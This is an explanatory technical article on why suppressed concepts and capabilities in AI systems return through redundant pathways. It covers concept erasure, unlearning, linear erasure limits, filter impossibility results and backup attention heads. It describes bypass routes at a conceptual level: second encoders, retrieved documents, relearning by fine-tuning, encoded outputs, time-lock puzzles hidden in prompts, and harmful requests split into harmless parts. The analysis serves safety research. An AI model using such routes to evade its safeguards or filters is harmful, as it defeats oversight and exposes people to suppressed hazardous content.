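# How Suppressed Concepts and Capabilities Return Through Redundant Pathways in AI Systems

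## What suppression means and how it can fail

Developers of AI systems often want a trained model to stop producing certain things, such as a living artist's style, nude images or instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Any change they make for this purpose is an intervention. It may alter the training data, the model's weights (the numbers learned during training), its activity while it runs, or the text and images it receives and produces. An intervention usually acts on one place, so the suppressed concept can return if the targeted information has other ways to reach the output.

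The image generator FLUX is a simple case. It reads each written prompt through two text encoders, CLIP and T5, which are neural networks that turn words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that guide the image network. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) remove a concept by retraining a small part of CLIP, then put the edited CLIP into FLUX and change nothing else. If the concept is Van Gogh's style, the edited CLIP garbles his name, but T5 reads the same prompt, and its embeddings enter the image network at a different point, as *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) describes. Whether the style still appears depends on how much the image network relies on each encoder, which the edit to CLIP does not determine.

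*Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) argues that erasing a concept from a text encoder also removes it from any generator that uses that encoder. This is plausible for earlier generators with a single text encoder. When a generator has two, the claim needs to be tested, because the second encoder may still carry the concept.

### Inside the model

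Text encoders and language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and a small network that works on each position separately. Neither replaces the vector it reads. Both add to it:

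$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position before layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the sum of what the attention heads write there, and $m_\ell$ is what the small network writes. The running total is the residual stream. Since every layer reads from it and adds to it, a head in layer 20 can read what layer 3 wrote without relying on the layers between. Two heads can also write much the same information, and deleting one then leaves the other's copy in place.

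Information about a concept also spreads beyond the word that names it. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) gives the example of the prompt "An image of Church". After CLIP's attention layers, the embedding at "Church" also carries weak traces of the surrounding words, and the same mixing happens across the whole prompt.

To find out what a component does, researchers use ablation. They set its activity to zero, or overwrite it with some neutral value, and see what changes in the output. A single head or neuron often takes part in many unrelated things, though, so many studies work with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. This is an auxiliary network that translates a residual-stream vector $h$ into a long list of features $z$, few of them active at once, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

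$$h = D(z) + r$$

$D$ is the rebuilding step and $r$ is the remainder that the features don't explain. A feature may correspond to something recognisable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and a researcher can clamp it, which means holding it at a chosen value while the model runs. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) points out that these features are entries in a dictionary that researchers fit afterwards to one layer, not native parts of the model. The standard way of clamping a feature adds $r$ back unchanged, so the clamp doesn't affect any part of a concept that lies in $r$.

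### Where interventions act

| Place | Typical intervention | A route it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filtering out documents on a topic before training | Inference from related documents; later training on the missing ones |
| Weights | Refusal training, unlearning, editing an encoder | Other weights that carry the same information |
| Activations | Ablating a component or clamping a feature while the model runs | Components outside the chosen set |
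| Inputs | Blocking or rewriting prompts | Wordings, images or documents that the filter does not catch |
| Outputs | Checking an answer before the user sees it | Content in a form that the filter does not recognise |

In refusal training, developers train a finished model further on examples of declining harmful requests. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) call this the primary safeguard against misuse. It teaches the model when to withhold an answer but does not aim to remove the knowledge behind it.

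Unlearning does go after the knowledge. The developer picks a forget set, which is text containing what the model should lose, and a retain set of text on which it should stay as good as before. A common recipe, as Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, set it out, looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

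where each $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the model predicts the text in that set, and $\lambda$ sets how hard to push. Minimising the whole expression makes the model worse on the forget set and keeps it good on the retain set. Note that the formula is about predictions. It places no condition on what the layers underneath still encode. Other methods work on the layers directly: the one that Li and colleagues propose trains the model so that hazardous text produces altered activations, with a penalty for any change on harmless text.

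A deployed system also includes software that can add text the user didn't type to the model's input. Retrieval software searches a collection of documents and pastes the relevant passages into the prompt. When the model calls another program, such as a web search or a code interpreter, the text that program returns, called tool output, also becomes input. A filter that inspects only the user's message will miss both the retrieved passages and the tool output.

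### Suppression and removal

Suppression keeps a model from expressing information it still contains, whereas removal eliminates the information. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that people who ask for unlearning regularly confuse these two aims. The cleanest form of removal is to delete the unwanted data and train a new model from scratch, which is often prohibitively expensive for a large model. Retraining removes the influence of the deleted data, but the new model may still learn the same capability from the remaining data. For example, an image generator retrained without any copyrighted images of Spiderman may still draw something close to Spiderman, because it has learned about costumes, spiders and comic books from other data.

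Shankar and colleagues put a grade between the two, in which the internal trace is weaker but partly recoverable. They reserve "true forgetting" for a model that behaves like one trained without the forget set and also holds no internal information attributable to it. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, instead sort methods by whether the designers meant to eliminate the knowledge or only to restrict the output, which may not match what the methods actually do.

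Methods said to "erase" knowledge may only suppress it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased when no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if light further training can recover some of it. By the stricter definition above, whatever such training recovers from the old weights was only suppressed. The term "concept erasure" is similarly misleading for image generators, as *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes the field's purpose as suppressing a concept during generation.

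Much of the evidence on language models comes from one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which measures hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* as published contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so blind guessing scores about 25%. The test is a proxy because a public list of dangerous facts would itself be dangerous. Academics and technical consultants instead wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to such facts, borders on them or forms a component of them. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Researchers use the test both to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a model has and to see whether unlearning has worked.

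According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a high score does not prove the model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. A low score is weaker evidence when someone has deliberately lowered it, because a model at 25% after unlearning may have lost the knowledge or may still hold it but fail to use it on questions in this format. The score alone cannot distinguish these cases. Li and colleagues recognise this and also examine the model's internal activations.

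### Three ways of return

Suppressed content can come back by rerouting, by resupply or by restoration.

Rerouting uses a pathway that already exists inside the model. A pathway is a chain of components or inputs through which information about a concept can reach the output. T5 is one such pathway in FLUX. If Van Gogh's style survives the edit to CLIP because T5 still conveys it, this happens without anyone adding to the system or retraining it.

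In resupply, the information comes from outside the model. Suppose a model has unlearned a chemical procedure, and a retrieval system then pastes a paper describing that procedure into its prompt. The model can answer from the paper. Bogen and colleagues connect this to what earlier work called "ununlearning", in which unlearned knowledge re-enters through the prompt and the model behaves as if it had never lost it.

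In restoration, someone briefly fine-tunes an unlearned model (trains it a little more on a small dataset), and the capability comes back.

Only rerouting is redundancy in the strict sense, because it uses a second working route that the model had all along. Resupply would work just as well on a model that had never seen the chemical procedure, provided it could read and reason. It is therefore a real vulnerability in a deployed system, but not evidence of what the weights contain. Restoration is harder to interpret because the new training may have restored access to material that was still stored, or taught it again. If training on some of the forgotten facts also brings back others that the training text neither states nor implies, storage is the more plausible explanation.

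A single experiment can mix rerouting and resupply. Suppose a language model refuses a written question about an object but answers when shown a photograph of it. This is rerouting if the photograph only identifies the object and the model supplies the rest from its weights, but resupply if the photograph shows a page with the answer printed on it. The attack success rate (the share of adversarial inputs that still yield the suppressed content) could be the same in both cases, so we can't judge a model's redundancy from that rate without knowing what information the tester supplied.

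### What a tester can reach

What someone can do to a model depends on their access to it. Someone with access to prompts can only type and read the replies. Someone who can supply content controls other material the model reads, such as an uploaded image, a document in the retrieval collection or a web page that a search tool will fetch, and may never write the prompt. Access to activations allows a tester to read and alter the model's internal state as it runs. Access to weights allows retraining, pruning or editing. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has all four kinds of access. Users of a hosted model normally have access to prompts and content, though some companies also sell fine-tuning, which lets customers change the weights without seeing them.

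Security researchers usually distinguish between black-box, grey-box and white-box adversaries. Shankar and colleagues define black-box adversaries as able only to send queries, grey-box adversaries as also knowing something about the model's design or the unlearning procedure, and white-box adversaries as having the weights, gradients and activations. Shankar and colleagues list relearning on small datasets as a grey-box attack, but it requires some way to change the weights, so this section groups evidence about it with evidence about attacks that use access to weights.

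Greater access to a model lets testers find more suppressed knowledge, but makes their results less applicable to ordinary use. A fact that no prompt recovers may still be stored in the weights, and a tester might recover it by altering the model's activations, but a user who can only type prompts may have no way to do the same. These tests also often search automatically for an alteration that makes the model give the right answer. Because the search uses that answer as its target, it may add some of the information that it appears to recover.

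### Causal handles and complete bottlenecks

Interventions inside a model usually start from an experiment in which researchers ablate or clamp a component and see a behaviour disappear. This shows that the component is a causal handle, meaning that manipulating it changes the behaviour, but not that it is a complete bottleneck, through which every pathway to the behaviour must pass. These terms come from *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026), where a component is a complete bottleneck only if no permitted change to the model's internal state can restore the behaviour while the clamp stays on.

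A component can be a causal handle on a concept without being a bottleneck for it. Suppose a concept appears in the output whenever the contributions of two components add up to at least 4. On a test prompt, the first contributes 3 and the second 2, so the concept appears. Ablating the first component reduces the total to 2, and the concept disappears, which shows that the component is a causal handle. But if the prompt is reworded so that the second component contributes 5, the concept returns even though the first still contributes zero. The original experiment was sound, but it covered only one prompt. A claim that the component is a bottleneck must hold for every input and every manipulation that the tester may use.

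Ablation can also mislead in the other direction. If the threshold is lowered to 2, the concept survives on the original prompt when either component is removed alone. A researcher who ablates them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both would eliminate the concept.

An intervention's coverage is the share of the pathways to a behaviour that it closes. Coverage is hard to state as a number because nobody has the full list of pathways for a real model. Bypass attempts can reveal an open pathway, but they can't prove that none remain. One response is to look for a bottleneck that the architecture forces every pathway through. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, argue that current image generators have one in the narrow layer between the text encoders and the image network, which all the text guidance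 has to cross. If they are right about the wiring, this layer is a bottleneck for prompts, but it doesn't constrain someone who can retrain the layer or the weights on either side of it.

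## What theory says about complete removal

### When everything passes through one place

Information theory gives a condition under which removal is complete. The mutual information $I(C;Z)$ measures, in bits, how much a representation $Z$ reveals about a concept $C$. It is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent. Suppose a model turns a prompt into $Z$ and then computes its output $Y$ from $Z$ and random noise alone. The data processing inequality then guarantees that

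$$I(C;Y) \le I(C;Z)$$

If an edit makes $Z$ independent of $C$, the right-hand side is zero, so the output is independent of $C$ too. The layers after $Z$ can't rebuild information that never reached them, however large or capable they are. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from a network's activations, starts from the same fact.

The inequality applies only if all information about the concept in the output passes through $Z$. If a second encoder's embedding $W$ also reaches the output, the bound becomes $I(C;Y) \le I(C;Z,W)$, and removing the concept from $Z$ leaves any information about it in $W$. Independence also doesn't guarantee that the concept is absent from the output. A generator that ignores whether the prompt names Van Gogh may still produce images in his style for 5% of all prompts. Finally, independence is always relative to a particular range of prompts, so an encoder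 that treats familiar wordings alike may still separate unusual ones.

### A bound on how often the concept appears

Real edits rarely achieve exact independence. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound for the approximate case. Its method retrains an image generator's text encoder until the image network can't distinguish prompts that ask for a concept from similar prompts that don't.

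The model is $M = G \circ \tau$, where the text encoder $\tau$ turns a prompt into a representation $z$ and the image network $G$ turns $z$ into an image. Let $q(z)$ be the probability that $G$, given $z$, produces an image showing the concept. Because $G$ stays frozen, $q$ is a fixed function. The concept risk $R_c$ is the average of $q(z)$ over prompts that ask for the concept, and $R_0$ is the average over concept-free prompts.

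The bound also needs a measure of how far apart the two groups of prompts lie after encoding. Take a class of yes-or-no classifiers $\eta$ that look only at $z$, and find the one whose rate of "yes" answers differs most between the groups. Twice that difference is the divergence:

$$d = 2\,\sup_{\eta}\,\bigl|\Pr\nolimits_{0}[\eta(z)=1] - \Pr\nolimits_{c}[\eta(z)=1]\bigr|$$

Now pick any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 and ask whether $q(z) > t$. This question is itself a yes-or-no classifier, so the share of prompts above the threshold can differ between the groups by at most $d/2$. The average of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1 equals the integral, over all thresholds, of the share above each one:

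$$R = \int_0^1 \Pr[q(z) > t]\,dt$$

Integrating a difference of at most $d/2$ from 0 to 1 gives at most $d/2$, and therefore

$$R_c \le R_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}d$$

For example, if the concept appears for 1% of concept-free prompts and the best classifier's "yes" rates differ by 5 percentage points, it can appear for at most 6% of the prompts that ask for it.

The proof is short because its assumptions are strong. The class of classifiers must include every test of whether $q$ exceeds a threshold, and $q$ may be complicated because it depends on the whole image network. Farashah and colleagues estimate the divergence $d$ with linear classifiers, so a low estimate doesn't establish that $d$ is low. The risks are averages over chosen distributions of prompts, and an attacker may search for a prompt that those distributions rarely produce. The risks also leave out attackers who retrain the model.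 A separate theorem in the paper shows that the training game has an equilibrium at which the two groups coincide, provided that the networks have unlimited capacity and some encoder can align the groups without spoiling other prompts, but it doesn't show that training reaches that equilibrium.

The most important assumption here is that the model has one encoder followed by one backbone. The bound still holds with a second encoder if $z$ stands for the outputs of all the encoders together. But for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three text encoders, the method trains a separate discriminator (a network that learns to tell the two groups apart) for each encoder, and each discriminator receives one token's vector at a time. A small divergence for each encoder and token separately does not imply a small divergence for all of them together.

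### Two encoders that report the same thing

Suppose a generator has two encoders, and each outputs one bit indicating whether the prompt includes a request for the concept. Half of all prompts do. Encoder A is wrong 10% of the time, encoder B is wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. An output with error rate $e$ carries $1 - H(e)$ bits of information, where $H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$.

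| What the image network can read | Information about the concept | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.636 bits | 90% |
| A only | 0.531 bits | 90% |
| B only | 0.278 bits | 80% |
| Neither | 0 bits | 50% |

Erasing A leaves about 0.28 bits of information about the concept, and the image network can still identify it 80% of the time. Even a perfect, thoroughly checked erasure of A therefore reduces accuracy by only ten points. The loss is smaller with more backups. A majority vote of three independent encoders, each only as accurate as B, is right 89.6% of the time.

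Erasing B alone doesn't change accuracy, because the best guess follows A whenever the two reports disagree. A tester who measures only accuracy would conclude that B is irrelevant. This is one way a backup pathway can go unnoticed until the main one is removed.

A small amount of leftover information can still matter. If a concept has two equally likely values, then by Fano's inequality any guesser's error rate $e$ satisfies $H(e) \ge 1 - I$, where $H$ is the binary entropy and $I$ is the available information in bits. A guesser with a tenth of a bit can be right up to 68% of the time, and one with a hundredth of a bit up to 56%.

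The information in the two reports overlaps, since $0.531 + 0.278$ is more than $0.636$. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, use a framework called partial information decomposition, which sorts what two sources reveal into parts. Redundant information $R$ is available from either source alone. Unique information, $U_A$ or $U_B$, is available from only one of them. Synergistic information $S$ appears only when a reader has both. The parts satisfy

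$$I(C;A,B) = U_A + U_B + R + S$$
$$I(C;A) = U_A + R \qquad I(C;B) = U_B + R$$

Goel and colleagues point out that these three equations don't determine the four parts. One part has to be defined separately, and researchers have proposed several definitions. Under a common one, B has no unique information if adding noise to A's report can imitate B's. Here it can, because flipping A's report one time in eight produces exactly a 20% error rate. That gives $U_B = 0$, $R = 0.278$, $U_A = 0.253$ and $S = 0.105$. The synergy comes from comparing the reports, which shows how far to trust A's answer. A is right 97% of the time when B agrees and only 69% of the time when B disagrees.

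### Two channels that reveal nothing separately

The information about a concept can also be entirely synergistic. Suppose two channels each carry the result of an independent coin flip, 0 or 1, and the concept is present exactly when the two values differ (the exclusive-or of the channels). Observing either channel alone leaves the concept equally likely to be present or absent, but observing both determines which it is. The redundant and unique parts are therefore all zero, and $S$ is one bit.

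Testers often check a route by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the concept from the route's activity. Probes on the two channels would each score 50%, so a tester who probed them separately would pass a system whose channels together reveal the concept completely. Ablation would catch this leak, since scrambling either channel destroys the signal. But ablating one route at a time misses redundancy, as the earlier threshold example showed. A tester therefore needs to both probe and ablate routes in combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each added route.

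The same example shows how giving each encoder its own discriminator can fail. Within each channel, prompts with and without the concept produce the same even mix of 0s and 1s, so the divergence is zero. But a classifier that sees both channels and checks whether their values differ identifies every concept prompt with no false positives. The joint divergence is therefore 2, its maximum, and the bound allows $R_c$ to reach 100%. Whether trained encoders ever divide a concept this neatly is an empirical question, but even a partial split would leave some of the concept recoverable from the pair, and separate discriminators could not detect that split.

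### Routes as paths in a graph

We can draw a model with many components as a graph. Each component is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second reads what the first writes. The concept enters at a source, and the output is the sink. A cut is a set of nodes whose removal breaks every path from source to sink, so it is a complete bottleneck as defined earlier. The minimum cut is the smallest such set.

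By Menger's theorem, from 1927, the size of the minimum cut equals the largest number of paths that share no node between the source and the sink, provided no arrow joins the two directly. If a concept has five such paths, no intervention on four components can close them all. The CLIP and T5 encoders in FLUX provide two separate paths into the image network, so a cut made up only of encoders must contain both. Removing the image network would also close every path, but it would leave no product. A useful cut is therefore one whose nodes can be blocked with little damage to everything else.

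The graph shows where information could flow, which may be more than a trained model uses. A cut based on the graph is therefore safer than one based on experiments that identify active components, because the graph also includes routes that are currently dormant.

Transformers have many separate paths because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. In a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, any of the 1,024 heads can in principle copy information about a word early in the prompt to the final position, where the model predicts the next token. These 1,024 paths are separate, so removing fewer than 1,024 components is not guaranteed to cut the word off from the next token. If the word is at the final position, the residual stream connects it directly to the output, and even removing every head and feed-forward network would not cut it off.

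The full residual state at one layer, meaning the vectors at every position between two layers, is a cut because the later layers compute everything from these vectors. This holds only if no other input enters at a later layer, as text does in image networks that take it in at several layers. The intervention must also cover each new position the model adds as it writes, since the lower layers there read the unedited states at earlier positions. A set of SAE features at the same layer generally isn't a cut, because the part of the state that the SAE doesn't reconstruct still reaches the later layers.

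This cut also carries everything else the model needs, so it can't be deleted. The task is instead to remove a single concept from the full state and leave the rest.

### Linear erasure and what it leaves

The method in *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, comes with a proof that covers only linear predictors, which compute a weighted sum of a vector's entries plus a constant. The paper defines a representation as linearly guarded if no linear predictor of the concept achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function (a broad family that includes the losses normally used to train classifiers). It proves that a representation is linearly guarded if and only if the average vector is the same for every value of the concept.

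One half of the proof is easy to follow. For a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on the real examples is at least as high as it would be if each example were replaced by its group's average. When the group averages are equal, the replacements are identical, so the predictor gives them all the same output. It therefore can't do better on the real examples than a constant predictor.

To equalise the averages with the smallest possible change, the method applies

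$$r(z) = z - W^{+} P\, W\,(z - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $W$ rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions. $P$ picks out the directions in which the rescaled data varies together with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the method removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept. *LEACE* reports that erasing 18 part-of-speech categories from the language model BERT removed 17 dimensions. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, removed 360, and a linear classifier could still predict the categories better than by guessing.

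The paper also applies the eraser at every layer, starting from the bottom, since each edit changes what the next layer receives. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, erasing part of speech this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relies on part-of-speech information in linear form, but it isn't evidence that the eraser removed all part-of-speech information.

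The data processing inequality can't rule out nonlinear recovery, because linear guarding does not make the mutual information zero. If the coin flips in the exclusive-or example are each coded as $+1$ or $-1$, the concept depends on their product. Neither channel's average changes with the concept, so LEACE leaves both unchanged. A network that can multiply the two values, even approximately, can recover the concept. Every layer of a transformer is nonlinear, so a linear guarantee at a full cut does little to limit what the layers above can recover.

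Even a linear score can reveal the concept if success is measured differently. Suppose an activation is always 0 without the concept. With the concept, it is 1 nine times out of ten and $-9$ otherwise. Both averages are 0, yet a rule that flags any value above 0.5 is right 95% of the time when half the cases contain the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the closely related point that a linear score can rank most cases with the concept above most cases without it, even when the averages are equal.

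The guarantee also concerns averages over the whole dataset, which can hide differences within subgroups. In a test on short biographies, *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's embeddings and measured the gap in how well a classifier recognised men's and women's professions. Erasure reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the edited embeddings raised it to 0.158.

The LEACE paper conjectures that guarding against nonlinear readers as well is computationally infeasible, at least without wrecking the representation, unless the eraser's designer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could hold the concept in encrypted form, and finding it would mean breaking the encryption. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much other information can survive when a representation is made fully independent of the concept.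 Its eraser achieves this independence, but it requires that the representations take finitely many values and that their distribution is known. A small sample may not be enough to estimate that distribution.

### Limits on filters

A filter on a chatbot's answers is a cut in the graph, because every answer has to pass through it. The remaining difficulty is deciding which answers to let through. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can classify every answer correctly by its meaning.

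For programs, they rely on Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, except in trivial cases, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given behaviour. A filter therefore can't always tell whether code that a model writes is malicious. They concede that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real computers lack.

Glukhov and colleagues have a separate argument for outputs of limited length. Suppose the model can rewrite its answers in any reversible code, and the filter has no information about which codes the recipient can undo. Any innocent-looking string might then stand for a harmful one, so a consistent filter must block everything or nothing. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this strict result doesn't cover filters that also check the prompt, where the user may have described the code.

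Their argument about harmful wholes assembled from permitted parts is harder to answer. A user requests several pieces in separate conversations, each harmless in itself, and combines them afterwards. A filter that checks one answer at a time can't detect the combination, just as one input to an exclusive-or doesn't reveal the output. Even a filter that permits only two different answers lets one bit through each time, and enough bits can spell out any text. But someone who assembles a forbidden text from single letters must already have the text. More generally, the user has to know which pieces to request and how they fit together, and that knowledge may be most of the difficulty.

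*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposes limiting how much a user can be expected to learn about a harmful question over a fixed number of interactions, and randomising the model's responses to stay within that limit. This fits the problem better than judging each answer separately, but the developer has to assume how many interactions an adversary gets and what that adversary already knows.

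*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for any source of varied, harmless prompts, there is some language model for which an adversary can write harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the harmless ones. The adversary hides the harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. The puzzle replaces the random choices that would normally determine a harmless prompt's wording. The filter can't detect the request because, unlike the model, it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

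The theorem for prompts assumes that such puzzles exist, that the filter is much weaker than the model, and that the model is built to look for puzzles and obey them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) defend the second assumption in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the conference version of the paper, by noting that Meta's filter Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest deployed models. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) also treats this gap as normal in deployed systems, whose filters have to decide quickly. Ball and colleagues defend their use of a contrived model by arguing that an outside filter ought to work whatever model it guards, so one counterexample is enough. That argument is relevant to a regulator who wants a guarantee for every model, but it doesn't establish whether a filter will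 fail on the particular model a developer has trained.

Ball and colleagues' theorem for outputs holds even against filters that run longer than the model, but it concerns harms that take far more computation to recognise than the filter can use. An example might be a business plan whose damage becomes clear only years later. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Nudity in an image is much closer to that case, so the theorem gives little reason to doubt an image classifier that looks for it.

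Ball and colleagues conclude from these results that safety requires access to a model's internals. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) makes a similar case on practical grounds, arguing that external guards do not use the rich information in a model's activations. But proving that external filters can fail does not show that internal interventions will succeed. Internal interventions could face the same obstacle, because *LEACE* raises the concern that concepts may be encrypted in the activations.

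Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, examine how much such impossibility results establish. For a model that can produce every finite string, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which strings the policy forbids. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter always exists in principle, because the forbidden strings form a finite list. This doesn't contradict the result on reversible codes, because Amer and colleagues treat the policy as a fixed set of strings, whereas Glukhov and colleagues let it depend on what the recipient can decode. Amer and colleagues don't analyze combinations of permitted outputs.

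They also show that the impossibility sets no lower bound on the average error. For any distribution of outputs and any finite set that covers 99.9% of it, a filter that passes only the permitted members of that set never lets a forbidden output through and wrongly blocks at most 0.1% of what the model produces. Nobody has a general method for building such filters, and a low error rate gives little protection against an adversary who searches for the mistakes. If adversaries account for a share $\alpha$ of uses, succeed with probability $\sigma$ and cause a loss of at least $\lambda$ each time they succeed, the expected loss per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, however small the average error.

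A monitor can block every forbidden action and nothing else if a developer can list those actions and the monitor can check each action before it happens and stop it. The monitor doesn't need to predict the program's actions from its code. But if the harm is in the text the program outputs, the monitor has to classify that text, and the limits on filters apply again.

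## Ablation experiments on backup circuits

To find out which possible routes a trained model uses, researchers ablate an important part and check whether the behaviour survives. They have done this most thoroughly for one small task in GPT-2 small, where they know roughly what individual attention heads do.

### The Mary and John task

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a good language model continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and the rule is to output the name that has appeared only once. They score the model by a margin, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-2 small had an average margin of 3.56 over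 100,000 such sentences and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

They also traced how the model does it. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others steer later heads away from the repeated name. Three name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

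Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences about other people, which removes the information about the specific name. The margin fell by only 5%. Eight other heads now copied the name, and Wang and colleagues called them backup name movers.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on their own prompts, setting the heads' outputs to zero. With the heads intact, the margin was 2.57.

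| Heads ablated | Sum of the drops when ablated singly | Drop when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group does little harm because the other group remains. Removing both does 1.9 times the damage expected from the single ablations. Even then, about half the margin remains and the model gets 71% of the prompts right, so these eleven heads are not a cut in the sense of the previous section.

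Redundancy of this kind also makes it hard to know when a description of a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues give the example of two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which is sufficient for the behaviour. A description that includes only one reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and the omission becomes apparent only when that circuit is deleted from the model and the behaviour continues. They therefore call a circuit complete only if it responds like the full model whenever the same parts are removed from both. Their own circuit of 26 heads reproduced 87% of the margin, but when they searched for the deletions that made it differ most from the full model, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the whole original margin.

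### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't depend on any of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that dropout isn't necessary. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They tested it on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer, which they named the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost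 score.

These responses can look alike, but another component takes over the work only in the first. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of the second. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to the score of an answer, and a later one reacts by subtracting $0.7x$, so the net contribution is $0.3x$. Deleting the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only $0.3x$. A researcher who expected a fall of $x$ would say that the network had repaired $0.7x$, although nothing has replaced the deleted component.

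Rushing and Nanda moved from special prompts to ordinary text and ablated single heads, using a million tokens for many of their tests. They define self-repair as the gap between the change in the answer's logit and the change in the head's own direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and deleting it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was partial and varied greatly from token to token. Perhaps 30% of it came from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Deleting a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division scales up what remains. They concluded that self-repair was "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation". They also saw the backup name movers copying names in ordinary text with nothing ablated, so these heads do more than compensate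 for missing ones.

### Conditional co-ablation

To find backups that single ablations miss, Gong and colleagues test each candidate head $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set of primary heads $S$. If $z_A$ stands for the model's logits after ablating the set $A$, the score is

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\bigl(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\bigr) - \mathcal{E}\bigl(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\bigr)$$

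where $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits, giving more weight to changes that affect the predicted probabilities. The first term is the effect of ablating $u$ once the primaries are gone, and the second is its effect in the intact model. A backup has a large first term and a small second one. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores about zero.

Their first proposition says why the second condition is needed. Imagine that the strength of the signal for the right answer is

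$$q + (1-q)\,b$$

with $q=1$ while the primaries work and $q=0$ once they are gone, and with $b=1$ while the backup works and $b=0$ if someone ablates it. In the intact model the factor $(1-q)$ is zero, so $b$ has no influence. The backup can then have the same activity, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing at all, and no score computed from those three measurements can separate them. After the primaries go, the signal depends entirely on $b$. This is an existence proof and leaves open how well hidden real backups are.

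The second proposition concerns what the two tests measure. With two primaries $s$ and $t$, the change in the effect of ablating $u$ is exactly

$$I_{us} + I_{ut} + I_{ust}$$

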